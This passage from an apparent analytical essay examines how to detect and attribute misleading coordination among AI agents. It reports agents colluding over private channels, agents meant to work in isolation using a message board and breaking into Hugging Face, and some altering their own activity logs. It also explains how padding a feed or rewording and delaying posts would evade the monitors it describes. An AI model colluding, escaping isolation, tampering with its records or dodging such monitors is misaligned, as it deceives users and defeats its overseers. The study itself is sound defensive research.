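But suppose the additive really is harmful and sixteen of the twenty studies found harm. A feed that accurately described all twenty would also have a salience of 1, even though no single study would prove harm. If the classifier applied its rule strictly, the monitor would flag a complete and honest account of strong evidence. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check whether several posts together establish a claim. Most scientific questions would require this check.

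An operator who knew the rule could also evade it. Adding sixteen irrelevant posts to the five alarming ones would lower the salience to 5/11, just below the threshold, though the extra posts might make the feed less persuasive.

### How the monitor performed

Hu and colleagues tested the monitor on 158 feeds that their agents had built around rumours. It flagged 144 of them, or 91.1%. Of the 14 it missed, ten contained a post that the classifier labelled as grounding and four had too little salience. For comparison, the researchers drew the same number of posts at random from ordinary reporting on each event and arranged them in chronological order. The monitor flagged seven of these 158 feeds, or 4.4%.

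The chronological feeds were an easy comparison because most of their posts had little to do with the claim. Their average salience was 0.09, compared with 0.90 for the constructed feeds. A harder comparison uses 80 feeds that the same agents built around true claims. Their average salience was nearly as high, at 0.89, but only 31 (38.8%) contained a grounding post. The monitor would flag any of the other 49 with a salience of at least 0.5.

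Hu and colleagues do not report how many feeds had a salience below 0.5, but the number can be bounded from the average salience. Each such feed falls more than 0.5 short of the maximum, and the 80 feeds together fell short by about 8.9, so at most 17 can have been below the threshold. The monitor would therefore flag between 32 and 49 of the 80 feeds, or 40% to 61%. The rate could be lower for ordinary reporting on true claims, because the procedure for constructing the feeds leaves out source posts that state the claim outright.

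The monitor also has to know the target claim in advance. An assistant whose user has asked whether an additive is harmful already knows the claim, but a platform operator would have to guess what a campaign wants people to believe. Checking many claims produces more false alarms. If each claim had an independent 4.4% chance of triggering one, an ordinary feed checked against twenty claims would have a 59% chance of at least one false alarm.

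Hu and colleagues then tested whether the warning helps AI readers. Four small models judged the 158 rumours and the 80 true claims with and without the monitor. With the monitor, their accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on the original feeds, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on feeds the researchers had regenerated with fictional names.

The monitor may account for only part of the improvement. Readers who had it could also answer "uncertain", and the warning told them to prefer that answer to "true" if the claim was only abductively supported. No group had the "uncertain" option without the warning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the option from the effect of the warning.

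The scoring also rewarded caution. It counted "uncertain" as correct for a rumour and wrong for a true claim, and two thirds of the claims were rumours. A reader that accepted no claims would have scored 66% (158/238). With the monitor, the models scored 68% to 77% on the regenerated feeds and lower on the originals. Much of the improvement could therefore come from accepting fewer claims of every kind.

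### When coordination is rare

A false alarm rate of 4.4% sounds low, but it would swamp the correct alarms on a platform where few feeds are coordinated. If 1 feed in 1,000 is coordinated, the probability that a flagged feed is one of them is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.911}{0.001 \times 0.911 + 0.999 \times 0.044} \approx 0.02$$

Among 100,000 feeds, 100 would be coordinated, and the monitor would flag about 91 of them. It would also flag about 4,400 of the 99,900 ordinary feeds, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. In the experiment, 95.4% of its alarms were correct because half of the feeds were coordinated.

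The estimate that 2% of alarms are correct is uncertain. Seven false alarms in 158 feeds are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 2% to 9%. At the low end of that range, 4% of alarms would be correct, and at the high end, 1%. If the ordinary feeds promoted true claims as strongly as the 80 constructed ones did, about 0.2% of alarms would be correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than about one ordinary feed in 1,100. Researchers would need to test the monitor on thousands of ordinary feeds to show a rate that low.

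An alarm still raises the probability of coordination from 0.1% to 2%, which is a reasonable basis for deciding which feeds to examine first but a poor one for suspending accounts. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, alarms from both would raise the probability to about 30%. Combining two checks that both react to strong, one-sided evidence would help much less, because they would tend to flag the same honest feeds.

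### Looking for traces of selection

Hu and colleagues also tried to detect misleading feeds from how models respond to them. They showed a model each post separately and measured how much the post changed the model's belief in the claim. The standard deviation of these changes is the feed's response dispersion. It would be high if one or two suggestive posts had most of the effect.

On feeds made from the Twitter posts, the measure had an AUC of 0.72, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Removing the post it identified as most influential made the reader stop accepting the claim in 15.5% of the misleading feeds, compared with 4.8% for removing another post at random.

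However, the misleading feeds differed from the ordinary ones in several ways. Agents had chosen the facts to suit the claim, but they had also rewritten them as a flowing story. To separate these effects, Hu and colleagues created artificial worlds in which they knew every fact, and compared the misleading feeds with several kinds of control:

| Misleading feeds compared with | Models | AUC of response dispersion |
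|---|---|---|
| Short statements of randomly chosen facts | 8 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Stories written in the same way from randomly chosen facts | 8 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Stories written in the same way that do establish their claim | 3 | 0.28 to 0.51 |

The measure separated stories from short statements almost perfectly but barely detected deliberate selection. For one model, stories that established their claim usually had higher dispersion than misleading ones. A threshold that flagged 10% of the short statements would have flagged 81% to 100% of the well-supported stories.

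These comparisons tested response dispersion, not the Grounded Monitor, but they matter to anyone evaluating this kind of detector. If the researchers had stopped at the first comparison, they could have reported a nearly perfect manipulation detector that only recognised a style of writing.

### Finding accounts that behave alike

Platform operators have long looked for coordination without judging the content. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that the usual methods assume legitimate users behave somewhat individually. An operator records what each account posted, shared and linked to, and when. A program then connects accounts that have an unusual amount in common and flags tightly connected groups as suspicious.

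In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested such methods against campaigns written by a language model. They inserted 5, 10 or 20 invented channels into real data from up to 195 Telegram channels that posted about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in mid-2025. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day, and usually four more that promoted a fictional story.

Most of the detectors counted matching posts for every pair of channels and adjusted the count for how much the channels published:

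$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\, n_j}}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of matches between channels $i$ and $j$, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are their numbers of original posts. Two busy news channels with 400 posts each and 20 matches would score 0.05, while two campaign channels with 14 posts each and 4 matches would score 0.29. Without the adjustment for post counts, the news channels would look more suspicious. A channel's final score was the sum of its five strongest connections.

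| What the detector matches | AUC for the campaigns it suits | AUC after a simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.53 if each channel rewords the message |
| The same link within an hour | 1.00 | No better than guessing if the posts contain no link |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.54 if posts are spread over six hours |
| Similar words within six hours | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.74 to 0.80 if the story has no distinctive names |
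| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 | 0.87 to 0.94 if each channel promotes the story once a day |

Rewording posts takes almost no effort with a language model, and delaying them or leaving out links takes none. The detector that compared meanings was much more robust. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

An AUC of 0.94 can still be of little practical use. In the quiet campaigns, on average, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the harder of these campaigns, each channel retold a vague story in its own voice. A threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the 195 real channels, or about 32 false alarms for eight correct detections.

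The false alarms were also more common among some types of channel than others. They affected 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector that compared words had a different bias during the war between Iran and Israel, when it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble one another without any plan. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that coordinated patterns do not always come from manipulation. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents on the AI social network Moltbook, also recognizes that coordination can be harmless or hostile.

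These methods do not depend on whether the posts are true, so they are suitable for campaigns that use only true statements. But the invented channels in the experiment all promoted the same story. Agents that each described a different study of the additive would have less in common, and the experiment did not test this.

### When the ordinary accounts are also AI agents

Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated version of Telegram, where a language model wrote the posts for both the campaign channels and the ordinary ones, and every detector failed. The detector that compared meanings had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in real data, but here its AUC was only 0.57 to 0.61. When set to catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones.

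The main reason was that the simulated channels were too similar to one another. The typical ordinary channel had a similarity score of 6.1 in the simulation, compared with 0.14 in the real data. This resemblance came from a common origin rather than a plan, as do the shared errors of language models. The campaign channels also published about 45 ordinary posts a day in the simulation instead of ten, which would have made the campaign harder to find in any setting.

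One model played every simulated channel, so real platforms should be more varied, even if many users write with AI. Orlando and colleagues' 2025 simulation also used AI agents as ordinary users, yet the campaigners' posts were much more alike than everyone else's. How well these methods work may therefore depend on how varied the ordinary agents are and how many different models they use.

The simulation also showed that a successful campaign can make innocent accounts look guilty. When ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them published their own versions of its story. The detector then wrongly flagged 6 to 11 of these channels. An operator who removed every flagged account would have punished some agents the campaign had misled.

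### A timing test on real agents

An unplanned test came in mid-2026, when thousands of AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board to pass one another the answers to research tasks. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, looked for signs of coordination in the timing of their edits.

The method counts pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within a short period. A program then shuffles the agents' names among the edits many times, repeating the count after each shuffle. If the real count is higher than nearly all the shuffled counts, the agents are editing alongside one another more than chance would explain.

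The first attempt gave a p-value of about 0.0005, apparently strong evidence of coordination. But the program had already discarded every pair that came from a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, and no shuffle could match that count. After Murtuza corrected the mistake, the test showed the opposite, that edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than expected by chance.

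The agents were nevertheless communicating. Murtuza found language typical of relayed messages, such as "relay", "cohort" and "urgent", in 31.6% of the revisions. The corrected test was sound, but it checked whether agents edited a page at nearly the same time, which they don't need to do to leave each other messages. A negative result from one such test is therefore weak evidence that agents acted independently.

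### Auditing what a group achieves

Researchers can learn more when they control the task. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate, for example by scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients. The auditor needs a formula that scores the outcome for each agent, a record of what the agents did, and a list of the agents suspected of colluding.

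For each agent, the audit calculates its regret, which is the difference between the best score it could have reached, given what the others did, and the score it did reach. It then compares the suspects with everyone else:

$$\text{coalition advantage} = \text{average regret of the others} - \text{average regret of the suspects}$$

Suppose two suspects each scored 9 out of a possible 10, while the others each scored 6 out of a possible 10. The suspects fell short by 1 and the others by 4, so the coalition advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. The auditor compares this with the same agents' advantage in a run without a private channel. Separately, another language model reads the agents' messages and rates them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

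Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and tested 19 models:

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise their joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The paper concludes that most models collude without being prompted to when they have a private channel. The count of 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence for this by itself. If the channel had no effect, random variation would still raise the advantage of about half the models, and it would raise the advantage of 11 or more about a third of the time. The result for agents instructed to favour each other is much harder to attribute to chance.

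The two measures, change in advantage and change in message rating, were also slightly negatively correlated across the models. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but did not act on the plan, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious, so an auditor who read only the messages would have misjudged both.

An audit like this would be hard to run on the woman's assistants. A researcher who knew all twenty studies could score a group of assistants by how close a test reader's belief came to 16%. A belief of 88% would show a serious failure, but not whether the assistants had colluded, since five honest assistants with the same poor search results could do equally badly. The auditor would also need to know whom to suspect. Finding five colluders among 100 agents would mean choosing from about 75 million groups.

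### Structure that no single agent has

Information theory offers a way to test a group without a list of suspects. Suppose that three assistants each describe an alarming study half of the time, and that over many questions the number of alarming reports is always zero or two. Knowing one assistant's choice doesn't help an observer predict another's, but knowing two choices makes the third certain. Synergy is information that the members carry only in combination, as in this example. Redundancy is information that several members carry separately, as when all five assistants describe the same study.

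Riedl applied tests of this kind to groups of language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), agents with no special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little alignment with one another. Giving agents distinct personas and asking them to think about the other agents produced complementary roles. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups performed better when they had both.

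An investigator therefore can't treat synergy alone as a sign of an effective common plan. Even finding both a common goal and complementary roles would not separate collusion from good teamwork, because an honest group that divides up the literature has both too. The tests also need many rounds of data, and the woman asked her question only once.

### Comparing the agents' internal states

The most intrusive method examines all the agents' models at once. Rose and colleagues train a probe on the internal states of honest and colluding agents, then use it to score each agent in a group. They combine the scores and flag the group as colluding if the total exceeds a threshold. The combined score can reveal collusion even if the investigator doesn't know which agents are involved.

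*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) repeated the evaluation with the published data. On situations like those in the training examples, the AUC was a perfect 1.00. On new kinds of situation, the best method for each model reached only 0.79 to 0.85. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest cases, these methods caught 17% to 23% of the colluding ones. If 1 group in 1,000 colluded, about 2% of the alarms would be correct, much the same as for the Grounded Monitor. Even that estimate assumes a 1% false alarm rate, which the data can't confirm. No part of the benchmark had more than 36 honest cases, so a measured rate of 1% means that there were no false alarms.

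The method also depends on the agents' internal states differing when they collude, and those states may not differ if each assistant has information only about its own study.

Access is a further obstacle, because no organisation can inspect the models that another one runs (Ghanem, 2026, *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*). Ghanem proposes a detector that would use only messages, timing and the agents' use of software tools, but has not yet measured how well it works. Other researchers try to detect messages that agents hide inside ordinary text, but their methods would miss agents that coordinate without exchanging messages. An investigator who wanted to compare the internal states of the woman's five assistants would need all five companies to cooperate, and would need to have started recording before she asked her question.

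## Working out which agent caused the belief

Suppose an investigator has established that the five assistants coordinated, and now wants to know how much each contributed to the woman's belief. She initially thought the additive was 50% likely to be harmful, and she will stop buying food that contains it once she thinks the likelihood is at least 75%. The five alarming reports raise her probability to 60%, 69%, 77%, 84% and 88%. Three reports would have been enough to make her stop.

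No single assistant caused her decision under the but-for test, because if any one of them had said nothing, the other four would have brought her to 84% and she would still have stopped buying. But the five reports together did cause it, since without them she would have stayed at 50%. A group of agents can produce this result just by having more members than it needs to change the person's decision.

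### Two measures of an agent's share

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss the same problem in an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of the voters caused the victory. Following an earlier definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, they count a vote as a cause if the result would have depended on it in a suitably altered version of events. The vote's degree of responsibility depends on how many alterations this takes:

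$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before one more switch would reverse it. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. In an election that ended 6–5, it is 1 for each of the six voters on the winning side.

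In the woman's case, two other assistants would have to stay silent. That would leave three reports and a probability of 77%. Silencing one more would lower the probability to 69%, below the point at which she acts. So $k$ is 2, and each assistant has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides what a group achieves among its members. Imagine that the assistants report one at a time in a random order, and that each gets credit for the difference it makes when its turn comes. An assistant's share is its average credit over all possible orders:

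$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \text{ with } i) - v(S)\big]$$

There are $n$ assistants, and the sum runs over every group $S$ that does not include assistant $i$. The function $v$ is 1 if a group's reports would make the woman act and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ report before $i$. An assistant makes a difference only when exactly two others have reported before it. There are six such pairs, each with probability 2! × 2!/5! = 1/30, so each assistant's share is 6/30, or 1/5.

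The degree of responsibility measures how close an assistant came to being decisive, so the five figures don't have to add up to 1, and here they add up to 5/3. The Shapley value measures what portion of the whole effect to assign to each assistant, so its shares always add up to the whole. The difference is clearer if the woman needs more or less convincing:

| She acts at | Reports needed | Assistants that pass the but-for test | Degree of responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
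|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | None | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 65% | 2 | None | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 75% | 3 | None | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 80% | 4 | None | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 85% | 5 | All five | 1 | 1/5 |

The Shapley value gives five interchangeable assistants a fifth each, whether all five were needed or one would have been enough. The degree of responsibility does depend on how many were needed, but an operator can lower each assistant's score on both measures by adding more assistants. If the operator ran 100 and three were still enough, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/98 and a Shapley value of 1/100, although the woman would be just as misled.

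Lawyers have their own fix for the but-for test, Richard Wright's NESS test, which Halpern (2014) compares with his own approach in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. The NESS test counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Any three reports would have been sufficient to make the woman act, and each report is necessary to the sets of three that contain it. All five assistants therefore count as causes, but the test doesn't measure each one's share.

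If one operator instructed all five assistants, the investigator can assess the operator's role without any of this, by asking what would have happened without the instruction. If each assistant would have picked one of the twenty studies at random, the woman would have reached 75% only if at least four of the five reports were alarming, and the probability of that is about 9%. The but-for test therefore works well for the operator, even though it is a poor guide to what each assistant contributed.

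### What the assistant could have done instead

These figures assume that an assistant's alternative was to say nothing. Other alternatives give other answers:

| What the assistant would have done instead | Her probability if one assistant had done so | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| Said nothing | 84% | 1/3 |
| Described a study that found no harm | 77% | 1/2 |
| Described all twenty studies | 16% | 1 |

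If one assistant had described a reassuring study, it would have cancelled one of the four alarming ones, and the remaining three would still have brought her to 77%. If two had done so, she would have stopped at 60%. An assistant's choice of study therefore becomes decisive once one other assistant changes its choice, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. But any assistant that had found the other studies could have prevented the mistake by itself by describing all the evidence, so its omission was decisive even though its choice of study was not.

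The mathematics does not determine which alternative behaviour an assistant should be compared with. An honest assistant often describes a single study, so comparing every assistant with one that describes all twenty may be too demanding. People tend to compare an action with what is normal, and Halpern notes that judgements of normality and typicality are well known to affect what people call a cause. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility, though only qualitatively. A figure such as "one third responsible" means little without the alternative used to calculate it, so an investigator should state both.

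### When one agent speaks first

Suppose the woman reads the reports one at a time, makes up her mind after the third, and never opens the last two. It seems obvious that only the first three assistants caused her decision. But each of them still fails the but-for test, because if that assistant had been silent, she would have gone on to the fourth report and reached 77% anyway.

Chockler and Halpern consider a case in which two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Their model includes which rock hit the bottle, so Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst may consider a scenario in which she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit the bottle. If the analyst rules out that scenario because Billy never misses, her degree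 of responsibility is 1/2.

The same choice matters in the woman's case. Her two unopened reports had no effect, so the last two assistants have a degree of responsibility of 0. If the investigator holds fixed that she never opened those two reports, each of the first three assistants was decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the investigator assumes that she would have read on until she was convinced, each of the three has a degree of 1/3. The Shapley value as calculated above would give a fifth to every assistant, including the two whose reports she never read, because it averages over hypothetical orders rather than using the actual one.

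### When one agent repeats another in good faith

An agent that speaks first can also influence what the others report. Suppose the first assistant publishes its answer, three others find it and repeat it in good faith, and the fifth describes a different alarming study. The woman counts five reports. If the three repeaters would otherwise have said nothing, removing the first assistant removes four of the five reports and leaves her at 60%. The first assistant now passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1, while each of the other four still has 1/3.

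The Shapley value changes too. The first assistant and any two others are enough to make her act, but no group without the first is enough. The first assistant's share rises to 3/5, and the other four get 1/10 each. An investigator can calculate these shares only by finding out which assistant copied which, since the five answers would otherwise look interchangeable.

The woman's own reasoning was also a cause under the but-for test. If she had counted the repeated study only once, she would have reached a probability of 69% from two studies and kept buying.

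A repeater that had no information about the plan is in a different position from an agent that carried it out knowingly. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which takes the average of the degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted:

$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_{s} P(s) \times (\text{degree of responsibility in situation } s)$$

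Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman who fires the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose a repeater considered it 5% likely that its answer would join a one-sided set like the woman's, in which its degree of responsibility is 1/3, and 95% likely that its answer would do no harm. Its degree of blame would be 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.02. If it had been certain that its answer would join such a set, its degree of blame would be 1/3.

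If blame depended only on what an agent knew, an agent could escape it by never checking anything. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. If the danger is well documented, the doctor's degree of blame for a patient's death is 0 based on what the doctor knew, but high based on what the doctor should have known. If the repeater's search results had shown that a rival manufacturer sponsored the page it copied, an investigator might raise the 5% to 60%, and the repeater's degree of blame would rise to 0.2.

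It is doubtful whether a language model considers situations possible in the way a doctor does. An investigator could instead use the information in the model's instructions and search results, but would have to choose the probabilities. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions, so neither figure shows who is morally or legally answerable.

### What happens when a post is removed

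Researchers can rerun an AI reader with different sets of reports, which they can't do with the woman. Five reports have 32 possible combinations, including no reports, so an investigator could show each combination to a fresh copy of the reader and calculate both measures from the results. Twenty reports have about a million combinations, so the investigator would have to test a sample.

Hu and colleagues ran their deletion tests on 223 misleading feeds about 37 claims, with six small and mid-sized models as readers. From each feed, they removed the post that had raised a model's belief the most when read alone, and separately removed another post at random.

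They measured belief as the natural logarithm of the odds, in units called nats. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. This scale is useful for comparing contributions because equally strong pieces of evidence add equal amounts. Each of the woman's alarming reports adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41 nats, even though the first raises the probability by 10 percentage points and the fifth by only 5.

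Removing the strongest post lowered belief by an average of 2.73 nats more than removing a random one. A drop of that size would divide a reader's odds by about 15, taking someone from 88% to 33%. The figures for individual models varied widely, from 0.08 to 7.71 nats.

The effect on verdicts was smaller. The reversal rates given earlier, 15.5% for removing the strongest post and 4.8% for removing a random one, include feeds that the model had rejected from the start, which left no acceptance to reverse. The six models originally accepted between 33% and 92% of the feeds. Among accepted feeds, removing the strongest post reversed about 30% of the verdicts on average (8% to 48% for individual models), and removing a random post reversed about 10%.

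Even the most influential post therefore failed the but-for test in most of the feeds that had persuaded a model. The other posts may have been enough without it, as the other four reports were in the woman's case. Some models may also have tended to accept the claim whatever they read. The model that accepted 92% of the feeds also changed its verdict least often.

Hu and colleagues also inserted the influential posts into 349 ordinary feeds about the same events. Belief rose by an average of 0.08 nats (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20), which would take a reader from 50% to 52%. It rose in some models and fell in others. A post that had mattered a great deal in one feed had no consistent effect in another, which fits the idea that its influence comes from the posts around it. However, the ordinary feeds concerned 251 claims and the misleading ones only 37, so the researchers probably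 tested many posts against claims other than the ones they were selected for, which could also explain the weak effect.

A deletion test measures how much a post changed the reader's belief, not whether the post should have changed it. If a feed about an airport includes an official closure notice, removing the notice will probably reverse the verdict, even though the notice is the best evidence in the feed. In Hu and colleagues' artificial worlds, well-supported stories produced much the same pattern of responses as misleading ones. The assistant with the largest causal share may therefore be the one that gave the reader the best reason to change her mind.

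### Finding the responsible agent in a log

Developers have a related problem when a team of AI agents fails at a task and they need to find out which agent caused the failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, credits a 2025 benchmark called Who&When with first defining the problem precisely. The task is to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the log of a failed run.

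*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of a root cause from Who&When. A step is a decisive error if the task would succeed when that step's action is replaced with a correct one, everything before it is kept the same, and the task is run again from there. The root cause is the earliest decisive error. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties, and it works badly on the five assistants. If the correct action was to describe a reassuring study, no single replacement would have changed the woman's decision, so her mistake has no root cause. If the correct action was to describe all twenty studies, every assistant made a decisive error, and the root cause is the error of whichever assistant answered first.

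*Beyond Individual Intelligence* distinguishes failures with a single origin, failures that spread along a chain, and failures with several causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations. Language models seemed to do no better than chance at finding the decisive step in the Who&When benchmark, which the paper attributes to the assumption that there is one correct answer. It recommends collecting different explanations from several models. This may well help a developer looking for things to fix, but an investigator who wants to hold someone accountable also has to choose between the explanations.

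Newer benchmarks allow better measurement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides 220 logs of failed runs and compares complete logs with logs of only the agents' outputs. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying part of a successful run and inserting an error, so the researchers know exactly where it went wrong. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested language models on part of *Who&When Pro* and on two other collections, AFTraj and Aegis.

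| Test | What the method had to find | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, outputs only | The agent | about 54% |
| | The step | about 17% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, complete logs | The agent | 65.9% |
| | The step | 30.3% |
| *Who&When Pro*, runs of one game-playing agent | The step | 56% to 59% |
| AFTraj | The first faulty step | 50% (GPT-4.1), 61% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
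| Aegis | The exact set of faulty agents | 21% (GPT-4.1) |

The tests differ too much to show a trend. Aegis is the closest to the woman's case, because several agents can be at fault at once. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right agents in about a fifth of the conversations. On a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, it got 50.0%, while a rule that blamed every agent got 49.2%. That score would be a poor standard for an investigation, since it hardly penalises accusing innocent agents.

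Training improves the results. *AgenTracer*, a paper presented at ICLR in 2026, reports that reasoning models were generally right less than 10% of the time, and that a small model trained for the task outperformed much larger ones by up to 18.18%. Jin and colleagues trained a method on the internal states of a language model that reads the log. Its first choice was right more often than that of the best earlier method, by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When.

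Some high scores may not reflect any skill at finding causes. In the *Who&When Pro* runs of the game-playing agent, one error was to declare a book ready to be placed before the agent had found one. A reader has to compare the statement with earlier steps to recognise this error. But Xu and Gao's simple classifier, which looked at each step separately, found it in all 311 runs because the inserted errors had recognisable wording. In 310 of the runs, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error because of how the researchers had inserted it. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

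*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of *Who&When Pro* because methods already score near the maximum on them. Xu and Gao's results are a reason to check how the methods reach those scores before relying on these methods elsewhere.

All of these methods work by finding a fault, and the woman's assistants may not have committed one. Their logs would show five searches and five accurate summaries. To detect the problem, an investigator would need to know about the twelve studies that found no harm, which none of the assistants mentioned, and about the instruction, if there was one.

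### The attack on Hugging Face

During an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its August 2026 report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation would score them. Although they were not trying to persuade anyone, the case is relevant because investigators had to determine which of a very large number of agents had done what.

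*‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) reports that 1,206 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 500 agents were therefore in contact with the attackers without joining them. An investigator who treated every agent on the board as a participant would have wrongly accused those 500.

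Investigators also can't work out an agent's causal share from the number of participants. Suppose, for illustration, that any 50 of the 700 could have carried out the attack. Each would then have a degree of responsibility of 1/651. But if all the others depended on one agent's discovery, that agent's degree of responsibility would be 1. To choose between such accounts, investigators have to reconstruct who passed what to whom and when.

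The agents' messages made this easier, since a written exchange shows who proposed something and who replied. The woman's assistants might have exchanged no messages. But some of the agents tried to alter the records of their own activity. An investigator can sometimes expose such changes by comparing an agent's log with what other agents received from it, but only with access to both.

OpenAI held most of that evidence. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who formerly led a team at the rival developer Anthropic, told Santos Paulo that the outside evaluators had limited access to OpenAI's systems and a tightly restricted scope. Such evaluators can check whether the conclusions follow from the records they saw, but they have to trust that the company left out nothing important.

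Attribution depends heavily on the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face could tell that something had gone wrong, but the woman has no such sign, so nobody may ever ask the five companies to investigate.

### Identifiers, signed records and shared logs

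Better records could help an investigator answer some of these questions, especially when the agents belong to different companies. An agent identifier is a lasting label on everything an agent publishes that identifies the agent and its operator. If identifiers showed that the woman's five assistants had the same operator, she could treat them as a single source. If she also assumed that the operator had chosen alarming studies on purpose, her belief would stay at about 51% instead of rising to 88%.

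An operator could avoid this by registering five companies, or by running freely available models without identifiers. Even accurate identifiers would not help if someone had planted the alarming studies on the web for honest assistants to find. The labels would correctly name five unconnected companies, but not whoever planted the studies.

Signed records address a different problem, which is whether a log is genuine. The company signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. If each entry also contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before, an agent that later deletes or alters an entry will leave a visible break in the chain, unless it has access to the signing key.

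If their timestamps were reliable, such records would show which assistant answered first and which ones copied it, and the earlier calculations depend heavily on both. But a signature on an accurate report of an alarming study proves only that the assistant made the report. It gives no information about the other nineteen studies, and a company could sign a log that was incomplete from the beginning.

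The log's contents may matter more than whether someone has signed it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, methods with access to complete logs found the decisive step about 76% more often than methods with access only to outputs, and being able to rerun the system improved this by a further 10%. For the woman's assistants, the most useful entries would be the instructions they received, the search results they saw and the studies they found but did not mention. An assistant that found all twenty studies and reported only an alarming one is more suspect than an assistant whose search returned only that study.

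Even if each company kept such a log, it would see only its own assistant. An investigator who could compare all five logs could find a common instruction or source page much more easily. Each company could publish only the fingerprint of its log every day, which would keep users' conversations out of public view, and later show the relevant entries to an investigator, who could confirm that the company had not rewritten them. The companies would still have to agree on who may ask for the entries and on how to recognise the same user in five systems.

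Even perfect logs of the agents' activity would not record that the woman had seen a television programme about the additive the week before, that she skimmed the second report, or that she had already decided to change her diet. An investigator could give the five reports to other people, or to an AI reader, and measure how much their beliefs changed with and without each one. This would estimate the reports' effect on a typical reader, but the woman may not have been typical.

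## Intent, responsibility and the law

An investigator who knows which reports changed the woman's mind still has to decide who should be held responsible. It could be the developers who trained the assistants, the companies that deployed them, whoever gave them instructions, or nobody.

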